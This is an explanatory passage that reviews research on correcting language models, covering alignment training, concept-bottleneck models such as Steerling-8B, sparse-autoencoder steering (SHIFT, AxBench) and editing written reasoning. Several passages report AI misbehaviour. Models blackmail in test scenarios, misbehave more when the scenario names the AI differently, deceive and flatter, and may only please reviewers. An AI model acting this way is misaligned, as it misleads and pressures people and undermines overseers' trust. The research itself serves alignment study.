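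Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large enough set of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

However, alignment training often generalises poorly, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

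The effect of a correction also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave. Models given different documents could end up with different values even after identical further training. A developer therefore can't tell how far a correction will generalise from its examples alone.

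### Habits that no table could list

Someone who favours training could reply that a table of corrections would be no use against flattery or blackmail, because nobody could list every flattering reply or every situation in which a model might threaten someone. Training can reduce both behaviours, even in cases no developer has thought of.

There is good evidence that specific habits in a language model can be changed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the test scores to decide what to try next. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*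 (2026) reports, for example, that the agent reduced privacy violations on three public benchmarks.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, did not do as well.

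This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on dilemmas like the tests did not help in the audit. One possible reason is that the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of a single test. They could also try many methods and keep the best.

The 30 minutes covers one training run, not the whole search. The method also needs a benchmark that measures the fault, so it would not have helped OpenAI's staff before they recognised that flattery was the problem. A lower rate of deception or flattery across thousands of test cases does not guarantee that any particular case has changed. For one wrong fact about Grete Stern, a line in a retrieval store is still quicker to add and easier to check and remove.

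## Named concepts and written reasoning inside language models

Language models lack named concepts that people can edit, and some developers have tried to add them. They can build a layer of named concepts into a model during training, or search a trained model for patterns and name those. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person can edit that text. Each method gives people something readable to change, but changing it helps only if the model's output depends on it.

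### Switching off "overpriced"

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts, much as the bird classifiers do. One classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative using 248 concepts supplied by ChatGPT, such as "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes". A program scored how close each training review was in meaning to each concept. The network learned to predict these scores, and a final linear layer learned to use them to label the review. The classifier labelled 98.1 per cent of test reviews correctly, compared with 97.8 per cent for an ordinary network. On three other sets of texts, their accuracies differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

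A person can switch a concept off by setting its value to zero or deleting its weights in the final layer. Sun and colleagues did this with "overpriced", because what counts as expensive varies between places and people. This changed the verdict on 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, including one that praised the lobster tails and complained about the bill. A second language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79 per cent) called something overpriced.

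The other 564 may have changed because of how the researchers prepared the training scores. They set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had suggested it for the opposite kind of review, so a happy customer's complaint about an overpriced meal scored zero for "overpriced". This raised accuracy from 93.1 to 98.1 per cent, but it also made "overpriced" partly a sign of a bad review in general, which is a form of leakage. The classifier had also been right about nearly all reviews before the edit, so most of the 2,726 customers had probably disliked their visit. The edit worked as intended but lowered accuracy by an amount the researchers do not report.

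### A text generator with named and unnamed values

A text generator has to choose every word, and no list of concepts covers everything that the choice depends on. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their generator, based on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, some unnamed values beside the named ones. If c stands for the named values and u for the unnamed ones, the score of each possible next word is

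score = w · c + v · u

where w and v are weights for that word. Training can put the same information in both places. Suppose "goal" gets 4 points from the "sport" value and 6 from unnamed values that also respond to sport. Setting "sport" to zero lowers its score from 10 to 6, and if the next-best word, "profit", has 5, the model still writes "goal".

To prevent this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the concept from u, and at the same time trained u so that the classifier could do no better than chance. They then set one concept to 100 and the rest to 0, let the model write without a prompt, and checked whether the text belonged to the requested category. They also measured *perplexity*, which is how unlikely the text is according to another language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

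| Texts (number of categories) | Right category, without separating u from c (%) | Right category, with separation (%) | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, concept model with separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 57 | 82 | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 69 | 95 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News (4) | 52 | 85 | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopaedia entries (14) | 21 | 76 | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Without the separation, the named values gave much less control over the text, even though they identified the category of existing texts just as accurately. A concept layer can therefore describe text accurately and still be a poor place to make corrections. Sun and colleagues regard the differences in perplexity as small, since broken text can reach about 500, but perplexity on Yelp reviews doubled. The only concepts tested were the categories that came with each set of texts, so the test doesn't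 show whether the separation would work for thousands of narrower concepts.

### Steerling-8B

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a language model with a much longer list of concepts. It announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that users could suppress concepts instead of retraining the model on thousands of safety examples. According to the June technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, programs extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts before training began. As with the ImageNet concepts, no person chose them one by one. People who saw only a concept's most typical words judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of ratings, and that they did not in 17 per cent.

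Like other language models, Steerling-8B computes a vector h before choosing a word. The concept layer divides it into

h = k + u + r

where k is a weighted sum of the named concepts' vectors, u is the same for unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and r is the remainder. The last step is linear, so the score of each word is also an exact sum of these parts. A user can see how many points "tenant-landlord legal relations" gave to the word "lease" and take them away.

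This is a weaker constraint than a true bottleneck. Since r is defined as h − k − u, the three parts add up to h whatever k contains. Guide Labs discourages the model from relying on r by randomly dropping it during training. In the finished model, k and u together account for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to word scores. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the output a person could change through k.

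Suppressing a concept also takes more than subtraction. Let a be the number of points that the concept's direction gives to a word. Some words have a negative a, so subtracting it raises their scores. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept about publishing, the model became more likely to produce "problem" and "breakpoints". The company therefore uses

new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

where s sets the strength, and it also pushes the earlier layers away from the concept. This protects the unrelated words, but a is the same in every sentence. "Penguin" is among the words that the publishing concept promotes most, so suppressing the concept would presumably also make the model less likely to name the bird in a text about Antarctica.

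Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, illustrates concept suppression with the example of a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. The model normally suggests legal action, and the aim is to stop it from mentioning landlord-tenant law. However, Nguyen systematically tested adding concepts instead. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, a judge model's score for concept presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while its score for text quality fell 16 per cent, from 1.633 to 1.371.

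*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) comes closest to testing correction. On prompts that invited harmful replies, the model gave one 80 per cent of the time. Guide Labs cut this to 29 per cent by suppressing the concepts involved and copying in the concept values of a refusal. The company reports a smaller effect from training a different model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 corrected examples. But copying in a refusal's values will tend to produce a refusal whatever the question is, and Guide Labs gives no figures for harmless prompts, so the test measures generality but not locality. The company says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

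The loss in quality from the concept layer is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the concept layer may not be the cause of the gap. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the layer and found a small loss that stayed constant with scale. The largest of these was trained with about 1/250 as much computation as Steerling-8B.

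A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training the concept values to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because removing a concept's points changes the word scores. But a concept's value could still carry information beyond its label, a problem called leakage. Guide Labs guarded against leakage early in training by often replacing the predicted concepts with the labelled ones. It phased this out in the last stage, when leakage could have returned.

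### Features that people find and then name

Steerling-8B also learned concepts that nobody had listed. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. Ordinary language models contain such patterns too, and researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders, as Motzkus and Bernhard did in a driving model. These features also come from training and are named afterwards, so a name may be wrong, and there may be no feature for the behaviour someone wants to correct.

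In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features to correct a classifier that relied largely on gender when it was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels didn't show whether the task was about profession or gender. On a balanced test, the classifier identified profession correctly only 61.9 per cent of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

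The researchers' method, called SHIFT, starts by finding the features that the classifier relies on. For a feature with value f, they estimated what would happen to the error if it were zero:

change in error ≈ average slope × (0 − f)

The slope is the rate at which the error changes with the feature's value, averaged over ten points between 0 and f. If f is 3 and the average slope is −0.2, removing the feature would raise the error by about 0.6, so the classifier depends on it. This method identified 67 features. The researchers read texts that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Many of the 55 responded to language about women.

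| Classifier | Profession right (%) | Output matches gender (%) | Profession right in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The groups are male and female professors and nurses, and 50 per cent in the gender column is chance level. Reading 67 descriptions was therefore almost as effective as collecting balanced data. The researchers could not do the same with individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

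The experiment was small, though, with a language model of 70 million parameters and a classifier that chose between two professions. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of features, and removing a broad dependence from a classifier is a different task from changing one habit in a chatbot. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times as large, with a language model judging the features. But it picked the candidate features using information about the unwanted signal, and SHIFT was designed to work without that information. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that needs fewer features and less computing time on the same biographies.

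Researchers have also turned SHIFT into a benchmark for comparing autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that at a standard setting, the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, which would suggest that training had made them worse. This is a reason to distrust rankings based on the score, but it does not invalidate the original correction.

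### AxBench and the replies to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared features with simpler ways of changing what a model writes. Each method was used to make Gemma-2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in replies to ordinary instructions. This was repeated for 500 concepts. A judge model gave each reply three separate scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

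One of the simple methods needs only a set of texts with the concept and a set without it. It takes

v = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

and adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA training | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

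Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels partly explain the last result, since they often describe single words and miss broader ideas. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add that many features only detect something in the input. One feature was active on the word "primary". When the researchers strengthened it, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing about primary things. Strengthening a feature that promoted "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

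Arad and colleagues strengthened each feature once on a neutral prompt and kept only those that made their own typical words more likely. In one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, this raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546, compared with 0.602 for LoRA and 1.075 for prompting. The average rises partly because the method discards features that don't work. In the researchers' other tests, even a lenient threshold discarded about 60 per cent of features. The method therefore doesn't help a developer correct a fault that corresponds to a discarded feature.

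Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) named features by matching them to tags on Stack Exchange posts, keeping up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and layer. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but prompting still did better. How to choose features remains an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual practice of taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production.

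AxBench scores methods on adding a topic, whereas most corrections remove a fault. Prompting has an advantage at adding topics because developers train these models to follow instructions. SHIFT did well on a removal task where prompting was impossible, since its classifier took no instructions. The two results are compatible, and a developer with a chatbot should still try an instruction in the prompt first.

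### Editing the written reasoning

A model that reasons in words before answering has the same form as the robots that write their own instructions:

y = g(x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the written reasoning and y is the answer, which again need not follow from z. Suppose a shop uses a model to decide on refunds. The model writes that the customer bought the kettle 40 days ago, that the limit is 30 days, and that the answer is no. A clerk corrects the limit to 60 days. The answer changes if the model based it on the limit, but may stay the same if the model mostly reacted to the customer's rude tone.

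With invented numbers, let t be 1 if the text favours a refund and −1 if it doesn't, let e be 1 for a polite message and −1 for a rude one, and let the model grant the refund when

2t + 5e > 0

For the rude customer, the clerk's edit raises the total from −7 to −3, so the answer is still no. The model can then write a new justification for that answer. In a strictly modular system, the weight on e would be zero, and correcting the limit would be enough to correct the answer.

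Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short at various points and asked for an immediate answer. They also replaced a sentence with a mistaken one and let the model continue from there. The answer often changed on some tasks, such as algebra problems, but rarely on easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning.

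If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake into its written reasoning, it may have ignored the reasoning, or noticed the mistake and recovered. Recovering would be good behaviour, so these tests do not directly measure how well a person's correction would work. Measuring that directly requires someone to correct reasoning that starts out wrong.

Such corrections can work. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes inserting sentences, such as a reminder of an instruction, into a model's reasoning. Open reasoning models followed instructions better and refused more unsafe requests with these insertions than with similar text in the prompt. Corrected text also helped the robots in Trinh and colleagues' tests and made some failed agent runs succeed in Ma and colleagues' work.

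A developer could make the text more binding by giving the answering stage only z. But z would then have to contain everything relevant, and in one of Bu and colleagues' maths pipelines it did not. Like other overwrites, an edit lasts for one reply unless the developer stores it as an instruction or trains on it.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some models can reason without words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called Coconut. An ordinary model turns its last vector into a word and uses that word as its next input. With Coconut, the model uses the vector itself as the next input for several steps before it returns to writing words.

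Vectors are attractive for reasoning because they can hold more information than words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536. A model can't use all of that capacity reliably, but a vector lets it keep several possible next steps open instead of committing to one, as a word would.

The clerk in the shop would no longer have a written sentence about the 30-day limit to find and correct, but could still put the right limit in the prompt or overrule the answer. An engineer might look for a feature that represents the limit, or splice in vectors from a run with the right limit, as SpeechSplice does for pronunciation. Both methods require access to the network and a test that the change worked. Losing the written reasoning matters less where it had little influence on the answer.

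### Whether advanced AI should keep readable layers

Julius Adebayo, the chief executive of Guide Labs, argues for building such layers into models from the start. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he contends that reverse-engineering finished models has produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this view. Its strongest technical point is that the concept layer adds few parameters. The layer makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters and, with the same list of concepts, would make up less than 1 per cent in the largest models. The company also found that its measures of interpretability improved as the models grew.

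SHIFT provides an argument that does not depend on efficiency. More training can correct a fault only if the training data distinguish it from the right behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a concern that the data will not do this for advanced systems trained on human approval. If people can no longer check the work properly, a model that does good work and a model that merely pleases its reviewers may get the same ratings. More ratings of the same kind would not help, but a person who could read what each model relied on might tell them apart, much as the researchers identified reliance on gender.

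The main argument against relying on named concepts is that advanced systems will need ideas that nobody has named. Sutton's history of speech recognition and chess suggests that a fixed vocabulary eventually holds a system back. Sun and colleagues and Guide Labs both added channels for unnamed concepts to avoid this, but the more capable such a channel is, the more easily information can bypass the named concepts. Separating the two worked in Sun and colleagues' generator, but with at most 14 categories. Guide Labs' training discourages only linear overlap between named and unnamed concepts, so nonlinear dependence could remain.

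Opponents can also point to alternatives. Prompting beat features in AxBench, retrieval is better for facts, and automated researchers can now train away well-measured kinds of misbehaviour. These are good reasons not to give up much capability for a readable layer in today's models. They are weaker when developers have no test that reveals the fault, because they then have nothing to train against and no obvious instruction to write.

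A developer could name only the few dozen behaviours that people most need to be able to switch off, and leave the rest of the model unconstrained. The developer would have to test each switch by using it on both harmless and harmful requests, and repeat the tests after every round of training.
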